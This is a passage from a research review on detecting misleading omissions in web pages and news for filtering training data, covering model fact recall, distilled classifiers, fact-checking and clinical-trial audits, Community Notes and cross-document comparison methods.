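The climate result supports the objection that a large enough model already knows the omitted fact and needs no outside reference. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) report further support in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. They tested models on true and false claims from nine datasets and measured how often a model ranked a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 84% from memory, higher than three small open models, which scored 69 to 75% when asked directly and about 77% when they also received search results.

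In these tests, though, the text includes the claim that needs checking. A claim such as "The city of Zürich is in Switzerland" makes clear which fact a model needs to recall. The remedy page never mentions untreated patients, so a model has to identify the comparison group, recall its recovery rate and work out that this rate undermines the page.

Models can fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if a model could produce it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where a band first played and which band first played there. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they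 failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered immediately and 11 to 12% when they could reason first.

Obscure facts were harder to recall. For the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts and could recall 85% of those without reasoning. For the least visited fifth, it had stored 94.5% but could recall only 63% of those. Even these obscure facts appear on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training data, whereas the trial of a little-known cold remedy may not have a Wikipedia page. The questions also told the model which fact to recall, so these rates probably overstate its chances of noticing an omission.

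Asking a model to produce the evidence matches the task more closely. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 claims that fact-checkers had covered in the last three months of 2025. Each model wrote a fact-check from memory, and the researchers compared its evidence with the evidence in the published one. The evidence matched on all three similarity measures for 17 to 29% of the claims, depending on the model. These measures are approximate; two of them agreed with human judges on 76% and 82% of a sample.

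The models matched some of these claims even though their training had ended before the claims appeared, at least where the developers disclose a date, because a new claim can depend on old facts. One claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can refute this if it has learned that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. Similarly, a model could have learned about a trial that a page about an old drug omits, if the trial ended long before the page went up.

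Making a model larger does not help it with a trial published after its training ends. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on facts that had changed since its training, such as company finances and drug labels. Without a search tool, the model answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that the fact-checking accuracy of an older model, GPT-4o, fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on later ones.

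Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o judged claims from after its cutoff about equally well whether or not the date mattered to them (84% and 82% correct). But true-or-false questions may hide a lack of knowledge. Fact-checked claims are mostly false, so a model can often answer correctly by rejecting a claim, even if it doesn't know what happened.

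A developer could work around the cutoff if models flagged pages too recent for them to judge. In *CANDY* (2025), a test on Chinese misinformation, models acknowledged their cutoff in fewer than 30% of cases on average. DeVerna and colleagues also found that models were poor at choosing "not enough information" when the relevant summary was missing. A filter built on such a model could pass a page about a recent trial without warning the developer that it lacked the information to judge the page.

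### What a small classifier keeps

Even if a large model knew the result of every trial, a small distilled classifier would score most of the pages, and small models store few facts. Calderon and colleagues tested four versions of Google's Gemma 3 on facts from Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion parameters, failed to store 23% of them, and the smallest, with 1 billion, failed to store 85%. The classifiers that scored the two web corpora of billions of pages have at most half a billion parameters.

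Larger models have far more knowledge, but this doesn't always make them more accurate at judging claims. On PolitiFact's scale, DeVerna and colleagues found a macro-F1 of 0.14 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.15 for one with 11 billion and 0.20 for one with 90 billion. When Bernardelle and colleagues gave Llama models the claim alone, moving from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on ClimateFEVER, by 3 on HOVER and not at all on FEVEROUS.

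Direct measurements of distillation don't isolate the loss of knowledge. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, the small classifier's average agreement with the two stronger models was 0.71 on a random sample of pages, only slightly below the large labeller's 0.74. Agreement changed much more on some labels, falling from 0.74 to 0.27 on text garbled during extraction and rising from 0.52 to 0.72 on technical correctness.

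The small classifier is very unlikely to store more technical facts than a labeller 64 times its size. Training on millions of labels may have smoothed out the large model's erratic ones. The stronger models also graded technical correctness without a reference, so a classifier could agree with them by learning what correct pages usually look like. High agreement on this label is therefore possible even with a large loss of factual knowledge.

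Measuring that loss would require labels from people who had the omitted facts. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) explains why the large model can't supply them. Its developers used a large model to label about 97,000 training prompts but not the test set, because otherwise the small classifier's score would measure only its agreement with the large model.

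Nobody seems to have published a test comparing how many misleading omissions the large model and the small classifier catch. Annotators would have to read the trial reports and label misleading omissions in pages about both famous and obscure remedies. Researchers could then score both systems on the same pages.

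## How annotators, fact-checkers and trial auditors handle omissions

Annotators who compared web pages with trial reports would do much the same work as researchers who audit clinical trials. Propaganda annotators, fact-checkers and the volunteers who write notes on social media posts also have to deal with facts that a text leaves out. Some look for a second source, and others exclude omissions from the task.

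### Schemes that stay inside the article

Writers on propaganda call the selective use of facts card stacking. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) drew up the main annotation scheme for propaganda in news. Its 18 techniques include loaded language, slogans and straw men, but not card stacking. They included only techniques that an annotator can judge from the article itself, and explained that card stacking "would require comparing against external sources of information".

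The remaining techniques were still hard to identify. Professional annotators took 395 hours to annotate 451 articles. They worked in two pairs, and the members of each pair first annotated independently. Their agreement on which passages contained propaganda was only 0.30 in one pair and 0.34 in the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a passage. Of the passages that only one annotator had marked, 53% still counted as propaganda after discussion.

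None of the 7,485 labelled passages in the finished corpus is labelled as card stacking, so a classifier trained on the corpus has no examples of that technique to learn from. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), which reports on a competition to build propaganda detectors, also used an inventory of 18 techniques.

More recent schemes differ. Menzner and Leidner's taxonomy includes cherry-picking, and Yi's annotators labelled omissions with the fact-checks in front of them.

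A checker can look for some kinds of missing information using only the article itself. JournalismAI's *Shomrim’s AI tool flags subtle news distortions* describes a system built by Shomrim, a non-partisan Israeli newsroom, in which several copies of a language model each look for particular flaws in one article. The system covers more than 30 patterns, some concerning wording or quotation and others concerning missing details, such as who was involved, when, where and why an event happened, and where the information came from.

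Shomrim's team tried the tool on an invented article about nuclear talks between the United States and Iran. The tool flagged a sentence saying that "voices from both sides" were discussing possible failure, because the article didn't identify the voices. It also flagged the headline, which said that both countries anticipated failure when the article reported only tension. The tool can detect these flaws because the checklist has a slot for each source and because the headline and the body are both on the page.

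The tool does not check the reported facts. If the negotiators had already agreed on a date for the next round and the article left that out, no empty slot would reveal it. The flags also need an editor's judgement, because a reporter may have good reason to protect a source. When the team showed colleagues the results for an article in a respected newspaper, the first flag, about the headline, started a heated debate, and two of them said they had thought the article was solid. The tool seems useful for prompting such debates before publication, while a reporter can still phone someone and ask, which is not possible with a filter for web pages.

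### Leaving the page

Professional fact-checkers don't spend long looking for gaps in a page. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) had 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates think aloud as they judged live websites. All of them could leave the site and search the web.

One task was to compare articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Another task concerned minimumwage.com, whose "About" page credits a nonprofit research institute. The page doesn't mention that a public relations firm which lobbies for restaurants and hotels created both the institute and the site.

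| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time on the College's first page, for those who left it | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Never left that page | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 25 |
| Average score for judging the College (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

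All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College. Seven of the ten historians commented on the College article's list of references, which they took as a sign of quality. Students praised the abstract, the bullet points and the lack of advertisements. A per-document classifier could learn to score pages higher for all of these features, and that might be correct for most pages.

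One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for the organisation's name. After reading about its history, he returned to the page and stopped at a phrase saying that "no group should be singled out" in programmes against bullying. He now took this to refer to gay students, among others, and said he would never have known that from the article alone.

Leaving the page was not enough by itself. One historian searched for minimumwage.com by name and got a screen full of results from the organisation she was trying to investigate. She gave up and went back to reading the site. The fact-checkers visited six sites on average before reaching a conclusion, and looked for sources that the organisation didn't control.

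The study is small, and Wineburg and McGrew chose sites whose backers were hard to identify from the page, so we can't tell from it how often careful reading fails on ordinary sites. On these sites, though, expertise in reading was a poor substitute for a second source. Most of the historians, who question documents for a living, missed what a fact-checker could find in a few minutes.

### Trials and their registered plans

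The fact-checkers had to search without knowing what they would find, but auditors of clinical trials often know what to look for, because investigators are supposed to register the outcomes they plan to measure before a trial begins. If the registered plan lists recovery within a week and the published paper doesn't report it, the auditor knows what is missing.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, audited all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each paper with the protocol written before the trial started if it was public, as it was for 29 trials, and otherwise with the registry entry. Investigators may change their outcomes if they declare the change, and the auditors counted declared changes as correct.

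The auditors found undeclared discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 planned secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes that the investigators hadn't declared as new.

Goldacre and colleagues recorded discrepancies without judging whether each one would change a reader's conclusion, so it doesn't follow that 87% of the papers were misleading. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites an earlier survey of 27 studies in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. The review also cites a 2024 study of stroke trials that found a strong association between negative findings and omitted outcomes, which suggests that the omissions aren't random.

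Each trial took between one and seven hours to assess. One researcher extracted the outcomes, another checked them, and a senior clinician repeated the work. Goldacre and colleagues know of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies they reported. In both cases, the auditors missed an outcome that the paper had reported in very different words from the plan.

The auditors sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Goldacre and colleagues posted all their findings on their website. A web crawl could therefore pick up both a misreported trial and its correction, but a per-document classifier would score the two separately.

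Some trials never reach a journal at all. To get a drug approved in the United States, its maker must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials, including those it would rather forget. Erick Turner's group used these files as the reference in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They looked for journal articles on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and compared each article's conclusion with the FDA's:

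| FDA's view of the trial | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read all 51 published trials would have seen 48 positive results, or 94%. In the FDA's files, 38 of the 74 trials were positive, or 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the full set did.

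An ideal fact-checker could flag the 11 articles that turned a negative or questionable result into a positive one, but not the 22 unpublished trials, because they have no article to flag. The 37 accurate reports of positive trials may each be fair, yet someone who read all of them would still overestimate how well the drugs work. A developer could therefore remove every misleading article from a corpus and still leave much of this bias in place.

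In a 2022 update, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. Publications agreed with the FDA on all 15 positive trials and on 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). This is a large improvement on the 11% the update reports for negative trials of the older drugs, although 15 trials is a small sample.

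The FDA's files on vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, contained two positive trials and five negative ones, but only the two positive trials appeared in journals. An author who wrote a page about vilazodone from the journals alone could report every published trial accurately and still omit the five negative ones without suspecting it.

### Automating the audit

Language models can now do part of this work. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI models to compare two versions of each trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, one from before the trial and one that included its results. Across 150 trials, the models identified 195 of the 203 planned outcomes that human raters had found missing from the later version, and 422 of the 431 outcomes that investigators had added.

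The whole comparison cost $0.13 to $1.80 per trial, depending on the model. GPT-4o took 96 seconds per trial, and a person needed about 27 minutes to check its answers. Much better models were already available when the study appeared, so newer ones could presumably do at least as well.

Both versions came from the same registry and used the same fields, which makes them easier to compare than a plan and a journal article. The plans were also vague. In the 75 trials where raters checked, 87% of the outcomes in the original registrations lacked a complete definition. If a plan says "depression" but names no scale, investigators can try several scales and report the best result without contradicting the plan.

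*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) addresses one step of the harder audit, deciding whether an outcome in a journal article matches a planned one. An annotator labelled the planned outcome "log HbA1c", a measure of blood sugar, as a match for "glycaemic control" in the article. The planned outcome "blood pressure" didn't match "systolic BP", because the article reported only part of what was planned. A vote among three open models with 7 billion parameters each reached an F1 of 0.78 on 2,496 pairs.

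An earlier team reported F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.90 with BERT, an older and much smaller language model, after training it for the task. Their test was somewhat easier because the data contained duplicates. Still, a small model can apparently do this comparison well if someone has extracted the planned and reported outcomes and paired them. Ajdovec and colleagues also started from extracted outcomes, so neither result covers a complete audit.

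Models did far worse when they had only the article. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) had 16 models check 150 trial papers against CONSORT, a standard list of what such papers should report. The best F1 was 0.887 for items a paper had reported properly but only 0.385 for items it had omitted or reported inadequately. Labelling every item as inadequate would have given an F1 of about 0.26 for the latter group.

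CONSORT lists what a paper should contain, so the models didn't need a second source for this task. They often detected that a paper didn't mention an item, such as changes to the trial's methods, but wrongly classed it as not applicable because they couldn't reliably identify what the paper should have reported.

GPT-4o was used in both kinds of test. Its F1 on inadequately reported items in the CONSORT test was 0.166, and in Ying and colleagues' comparison it performed about as well as the other two models. The tests differ in several ways, including the detailed worked examples in Ying and colleagues' prompts, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of adding a second document. But matching two lists of outcomes is surely easier than noticing what is missing from one paper.

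### True stories about vaccines on Facebook

News stories have no registered plan to compare them with, and fact-checkers examine only a few of them. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand examined the consequences for stories about COVID-19 vaccines on Facebook. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) summarises the results, some measured and some modelled.

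The exposure figures are measurements from Facebook's data, which covered 13,206 widely viewed links about the vaccines from the first three months of the rollout. These links received 2.7 billion views in total, and the ones that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 0.3% of the views. One story from a reputable news outlet, about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline suggested that the vaccine was responsible.

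To estimate the stories' effect, the researchers showed 130 headlines to thousands of survey participants and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. They then used crowd ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of all 13,206 links, and combined the predictions with the view counts. Flagged misinformation was more persuasive per view, but so few people saw it that unflagged stories casting doubt on the vaccine reduced vaccination intentions an estimated 46 times as much overall.

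Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) reports that the unflagged stories had an estimated effect of 2.3 percentage points. Allen converts this into about 3 million unvaccinated people, using what she calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. That number is much less certain than the view counts because it depends on predictions for about 13,000 links that participants never saw, and on the assumption that people acted on the intentions they reported.

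The factor of 46 is also not an estimate of the harm done by omission, because the researchers classified stories by whether they raised doubts about the vaccine and whether fact-checkers had flagged them, without needing to establish what any story had left out. The unflagged group could include fair reports of real side effects as well as falsehoods that nobody had checked.

Allen gives a clearer example of omission, which comes from the 2020 election. The most popular story on Facebook before the election was about military ballots, mostly for Donald Trump, that someone had found in the trash. The story was true, but the headline didn't mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

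Fact-checkers' flags covered very little of the material that discouraged vaccination, so a developer who used those flags as training labels would miss most of it. The exposure figures don't apply directly to pretraining, because a language model learns from the copies of a story in its training data, regardless of how many people viewed it. A story with 54.9 million views might appear in a web crawl once, or a few hundred times if other sites copied it.

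### Community Notes

In the Community Notes programme on the social media platform X, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and X displays a note if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Contributors indicate on a form why the post may be misleading, and one option is "a misrepresentation or missing important context". Because this option combines two problems, the number of contributors who choose it overstates how often they object to an omission alone. The form also requires links to outside sources, as *Request a Note* (2025) shows.

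*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which 55% of the links in Community Notes went to news sites, 18% to research, 9% to encyclopaedias and 9% to social media. In the paper's own collection of 664,000 English notes, at least 5% linked to a fact-checking source.

They also labelled 400 pairs of posts and notes by hand. Contributors cited fact-checks mainly to discredit a claim's source or to provide scientific evidence. They rarely used them to supply missing context, which they often found elsewhere. One post, for example, presented an electoral map as evidence of fraud in California in 2020. The note explained that the map showed Ronald Reagan's re-election in 1984 and linked to Wikipedia. An archive of published fact-checks would therefore be a poor reference for many omissions, because the missing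 fact is often in an ordinary article.

Most posts have no note, which limits the notes' usefulness as training labels. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Contributors had written a note on 15.6% of them, and X had displayed one on 3.3%. Of the posts that Grok judged accurate, nearly 90% had no note, and X displayed one on fewer than 2%. True posts that mislead by omission should be in that last group, along with false posts that Grok wrongly judged accurate.

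Those two figures can't show how rare such posts are, because contributors may never have looked at most of the others. The lack of a note is therefore also weak evidence that nothing is missing from a post. X never displays notes that defend a post as accurate, but it includes them in the data it releases. Borenstein and colleagues set aside about 268,000 English notes of this kind, which could give a classifier examples of posts that someone had examined and considered fair.

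Contributors' notes also appear to reduce engagement less for missing context than for some other problems. In an exploratory analysis, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that the largest reductions were associated with concerns about altered media and misleading satire.

Developers have begun to give parts of the job to language models, which they supply with evidence. The system in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) uses evidence in its prompt to decide whether a post needs a note, and it can answer that the evidence is insufficient. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) tests whether models can reuse existing notes for posts on another platform, Bluesky. The model receives the new post, the note and the note's original post. Under its instructions, a note can apply to a true post if it supplies context that prevents a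 misleading interpretation. Someone has already found the missing fact, so the model only has to recognise whether the new post needs it.

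## Comparing documents about the same event

Most web pages have no note from a volunteer, but another page about the same event may contain the missing fact. Cross-document comparison means grouping documents about one event or question and looking for facts that some include and others lack. The documents that include a fact serve as the reference for those that lack it.

Even an elaborate detector cannot compare accounts of an event if it reads only one article at a time. In *MABPD* (2026), several language-model agents debate, without outside sources, whether a news article is biased. Their debate cannot supply a fact that none of the agents already had. The system missed 341 biased articles in a collection of 4,121. The researchers sorted 100 of these misses by hand and found that 46 were omissions, more than any other type.

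### Pooling and subtracting statements

Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Filling the Blanks*, worked out a full version of the method for news, using a dataset they call Cherry. Their program groups news reports by event and splits them into sentences, treating each sentence as one statement. It pools the statements from all the reports on an event, picks out the important ones, and subtracts those that a given report contains. What remains is that report's list of omissions:

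c_i = {s ∈ S_e : f(s, d) = 1} − d_i

S_e is the pool of statements about event e, and d_i is the set of statements in report i. The classifier f takes a statement s and another report d on the same event, and returns 1 if s is important.

Suppose that three websites report on the trial of the cold tablets:

- Report A: "Of 200 patients who took the tablets, 180 recovered within a week. The tablets go on sale in March."
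- Report B: "Of 200 patients who took the tablets, 180 recovered within a week. Of 200 who took nothing, 181 did."
- Report C: "Nine in ten patients who took the tablets recovered within a week. The tablets reach the shops in March. The maker's shares rose 4%."

The pool contains four different statements. Suppose that f marks all of them as important except the share price:

| Statement | Report A | Report B | Report C | Important |
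|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 of 200 treated patients recovered | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 181 of 200 untreated patients recovered | no | yes | no | yes |
| The tablets go on sale in March | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The maker's shares rose 4% | no | no | yes | no |

Subtraction finds one omission in each report. Reports A and C leave out the recovery rate of the untreated patients, and report B leaves out the sale date. The method finds the missing recovery rate without needing a model that has memorized the trial or a person who knows what to look for. But it also flags report B, the only fair report. A filter that counted omissions would give all three reports the same score.

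The program must also recognise that "nine in ten" and "180 of 200" are the same result. It checks whether a report contains a statement by measuring how similar the sentences are in meaning or by asking a language model. In an earlier version of the paper, *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (2024), Jaradat and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen similarity threshold makes the program miss paraphrases and report them as omissions. The program can also group articles incorrectly. If it puts one of an outlet's two articles about an event in the wrong group, whatever that article reported will look like an omission by the outlet.

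### Testing the judgement of importance

To train and test f, Jaradat and colleagues collected reports that 41 outlets published between December 2019 and January 2021, and chose 82 controversial events with heavy coverage. Ten annotators from one university lab read a neutral report on an event, such as one from Reuters, and then rated the importance of statements about the event from other reports. The dataset has 3,346 examples, and the main tests measured how well f separated the statements rated "very important" from the rest.

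The most informative test used BERT, a small language model with 110 million parameters. It judged each statement either alone or with 100 words of neutral coverage of the event:

| Input | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement alone | 0.619 | 0.617 |
| Statement and 100 words of neutral coverage | 0.846 | 0.870 |

The F1 of 0.870 is slightly suspect. Jaradat and colleagues call it a macro-F1, but with two classes a macro-F1 can't be higher than the accuracy, so they may have calculated it differently. Accuracy is a safer guide, and it also improved a lot. About 64% of the examples were "very important", so a program that always gave this label would have been right about 64% of the time, slightly more often than BERT without context. But that program's macro-F1 would have been only 0.39, so BERT did learn something from the statements alone.

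With 500 words of context, Longformer-large reached an accuracy of 0.897. It has 435 million parameters, about as many as the classifiers that scored the web corpora of billions of pages. A model of that size stores few facts, but it can apparently estimate how important a fact is quite well when another document supplies the context.

The context doesn't have to be neutral. Jaradat and colleagues also took one left-leaning and one right-leaning report on each event, had GPT-3.5 summarise them together, and used the summary as context. Their charts show performance comparable to that with neutral coverage. This helps developers because finding two sources that disagree is probably easier than certifying one as neutral. However, the result depends partly on what GPT-3.5 kept in the summary.

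The dataset's design makes the gain from context look somewhat larger than it is. The annotators read a neutral report before rating the statements, and the model then received an extract from a neutral report. Part of the gain may come simply from learning which event a statement is about, or from checking whether the neutral report contains the same information. A fact missing from the neutral report could then look unimportant to both the annotators and the model, even though its readers most need such facts.

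Another problem is that the annotators rated whether a statement mattered to the event, not whether leaving it out would change what readers concluded. In the paper's example, three outlets report that President Trump plans to attend the economic forum in Davos. Jaradat and colleagues cite CNBC's omission of Trump's attendance the previous year as an instance of cherry-picking. But CNBC did report that he had skipped the most recent forum, and few readers would think differently about the trip if they knew about the earlier visit.

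### Scores for whole outlets

Jaradat and colleagues tested the full pipeline only indirectly. They ran it on 2,453 other events and calculated each outlet's average number of omissions per report. If the pipeline detects slanted selection, outlets with stronger political leanings should have higher averages. The averages had a correlation of 0.28 (p = 0.10) with bias ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.32 (p = 0.06) with those from AllSides. Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5% level.

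The averages for each group of outlets show why the scores are hard to interpret:

| Rating | Outlets | Average omissions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 15.1 |
| Left of centre | 15 | 10.3 |
| Centre | 2 | 8.4 |
| Right of centre | 5 | 8.3 |
| Right | 7 | 8.9 |

The pool for each event had about 40 statements on average, and even the two centrist outlets left out about eight that the program rated as important. Most of these omissions presumably reflect ordinary brevity or paraphrases that the program failed to match. Because the score simply counts omissions, outlets that write shorter reports tend to score higher. The left-leaning outlets stand out, but there are only six, and nobody checked whether their missing statements would have changed a reader's mind.

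In another test, the program inserted missing statements from the opposing side into about 100 slanted reports. The reports' average similarity to a neutral report on the same event rose from 0.619 to 0.695. Some increase was likely anyway, because the model had probably used such a neutral report to judge which statements were important. Nine people also rated 30 of the rewritten reports and found them somewhat more balanced.

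In an earlier study, *Omission of Information*, Ehrhardt, Spinde and colleagues compared outlets without grouping their articles by event. They took 76,221 articles by nine American outlets from Common Crawl and counted which people, places and organisations each outlet mentioned together. They tried to use these counts to tell whether two outlets had the same political slant, and their best method reached an F1 of 0.51. They described this as a first step towards detecting omission. The counts can miss omissions because two outlets can mention the same people while reporting different facts about them.

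### What earlier comparisons found

Researchers began by comparing single sentences. In *Annotating omission in statement pairs*, Martínez Alonso, Delamaire and Sagot (2017) collected 500 pairs of full and shortened statements from online news. Annotators decided whether the short version left out anything substantial. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.67 between two experts who labelled 100 of the pairs and 0.52 among paid crowd workers who labelled the whole set.

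Both figures are well above the 0.18 for context bias in Wessel and colleagues' study. The tasks differ a lot, but one reason may be that these annotators could all see what was missing. Longer instructions didn't help the crowd workers. When the form listed examples of substantial information, such as time, place and cause, their agreement was 0.49 and they took almost twice as long.

A simple classifier reached an F1 of 0.88 on the pairs that the experts had labelled. Most of those pairs were omissions, so labelling every pair an omission would have scored 0.84. Accuracy is more informative here, at 0.82 for the classifier and 0.73 for the same baseline. The task was also much easier than judging a web page, because the classifier received the full version and only had to decide whether the deleted words mattered.

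In *Context in Informational Bias Detection*, van den Berg and Markert (2020) compared whole articles about 100 events, each covered by Fox News, the *New York Times* and the *Huffington Post*. They looked for sentences whose content sways readers even when the wording is neutral. For example, a report that Mike Huckabee was running for president mentioned that he had been the longest-serving governor of Arkansas. This is a plain fact, but annotators judged that it reflected well on him in that context.

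A model that read each sentence alone had an F1 of 0.42. Adding the three outlets' articles on the event raised it to 0.44. Recall rose from 0.41 to 0.50 while precision fell from 0.43 to 0.40, so the model found more slanted sentences but also raised more false alarms. The largest gain was on politically centrist articles, where the wording probably contains fewer clues. *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection* (Guo and Zhu, 2022) also used other outlets' coverage and improved on earlier results. Both studies concern information that a writer added, which is at least present in the text for a model to find.

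*All Things Considered* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to addressing omission by studying which events each side chooses to report. For example, after President Biden visited Uvalde, the Texas town where a gunman had attacked a school, the *Washington Post* included a survivor's request for safer schools, while the *New York Post* included fact-checkers' verdicts against one of Biden's claims about guns. Liu and colleagues trained models to predict whether an article leaned left or right from the events it mentioned. The macro-F1 was 0.64 when the model was given one article at a time and 0.88 when it could compare articles on the same story.

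The increase is large, but part of it may come from how AllSides, the source of the data, selects articles. AllSides groups articles to show how opposing sides cover a story, so a model that classifies one article as left-leaning can predict that another in the group leans right. Comparing articles helped much less with identifying the partisan facts themselves. On 50 human-annotated articles, the best model had an F1 score of 0.34, compared with 0.29 for random guessing.

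Coverage by only one side is weak evidence that an event is partisan. Almost all the partisan events in these articles appeared on one side only (98% of those in left-leaning articles and 95% of those in right-leaning ones), but the articles also differ in many details that favour neither side. When Liu and colleagues discouraged the model from picking events that both sides had reported, its F1 rose only from 0.333 to 0.335. The model also had to learn from labels for whole articles, without any examples of partisan events, so better training might raise the score. The test covered just two issues, a mass shooting and abortion. So far, the comparison is far better at identifying which side an article is on than at identifying the facts that make it partisan.

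### When a model has both texts

Even a model that receives the missing fact may not recognise that it matters. The benchmark in *What's Left Unsaid?* tests this directly, because the model gets both the news preview and the full article, and has to decide whether the preview misleads. Half of the 1,000 test previews do. The models included several versions of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

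| Model | Misleading previews found | Precision | Fair previews passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 42% | 0.89 | 95% |
| The same, with reasoning | 71% | 0.69 | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 76% | 0.96 | 96% |
| The 8-billion model after special training | 88% | 0.84 | 84% |

When given the full article, the smallest model missed more than half of the misleading previews, and the largest missed about a quarter. About two thirds of the misleading previews left out background or conditions, so the model had to identify how a detail later in the article changed the meaning of the headline.

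To find the source of the errors, the researchers gave the models GPT-4.1's descriptions of what a reader would conclude from the preview and from the article. This raised the small model's accuracy by 13 percentage points but barely helped the larger ones. The larger models could apparently work out both conclusions, but they often didn't judge the difference to be substantial.

The special training taught the small model to use such descriptions and explain its verdict. Afterward it found more of the misleading previews than the model almost thirty times its size, but it also flagged 16% of the fair ones. For every 1,000 previews in a collection where one in ten misleads, the small model would flag 88 misleading previews and 144 fair ones, while the largest model would flag 76 misleading and 36 fair.

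These figures are probably optimistic for web pages. The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 labeled the previews, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed, which removed many borderline cases. Human annotators then agreed with more than 94% of the labels in the test set. For each preview, the tested models also received exactly one reference, which was certain to cover the same story. A program that compares web pages would first have to find the reference, and might find several that disagree. However, the test included only open models, and newer ones may do better.

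### Where comparison fails

Many pages have no counterpart to be compared with. Jaradat and colleagues chose heavily covered events, and their grouping method requires at least two reports. News reports also have a date and a recognisable event, whereas a page about a little-known cold remedy may be the only independent page on the subject. If a group has only one page, the pool contains only that page's statements, and subtracting them leaves nothing. The program then reports no omissions, as it would for a page that had passed a thorough comparison. A developer would need to store the number of other sources with the score, because otherwise the most obscure pages would look the most complete.

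Several documents can still share an omission. If report B in the invented example didn't exist, the untreated patients' recovery rate would not appear in the documents being compared, and the comparison would find nothing missing from reports A and C. The 22 unpublished antidepressant trials in Turner's study would cause this problem on a larger scale, because no comparison of journal articles could recover their results.

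Some definitions of omission also exclude information that every outlet leaves out. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) defines an article as biased by omission if it doesn't mention a stakeholder who appears in other articles. If every outlet ignores the same stakeholder, none of them is biased under this definition.

Bose (2026), in *NewsLens*, tried to list what both political sides leave out. One model reads an article from a progressive and a conservative viewpoint, and a final step lists the facts that both readings miss. But the model works from the article alone, so any missing fact must come from its stored knowledge. Bose tested the system on 15 articles, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and did not check whether the listed omissions were real.

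Several reports may also be copies of a single report. *What's in the News?* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) points out that journalists often reuse other outlets' reports, agency copy and press releases, usually without citing them. In the Davos example, Reuters and the right-leaning site NewsMax published identical reports, presumably because NewsMax ran the Reuters story. The paper says that two of the three outlets mentioned Trump's earlier visit, but only one newsroom had decided to include it.

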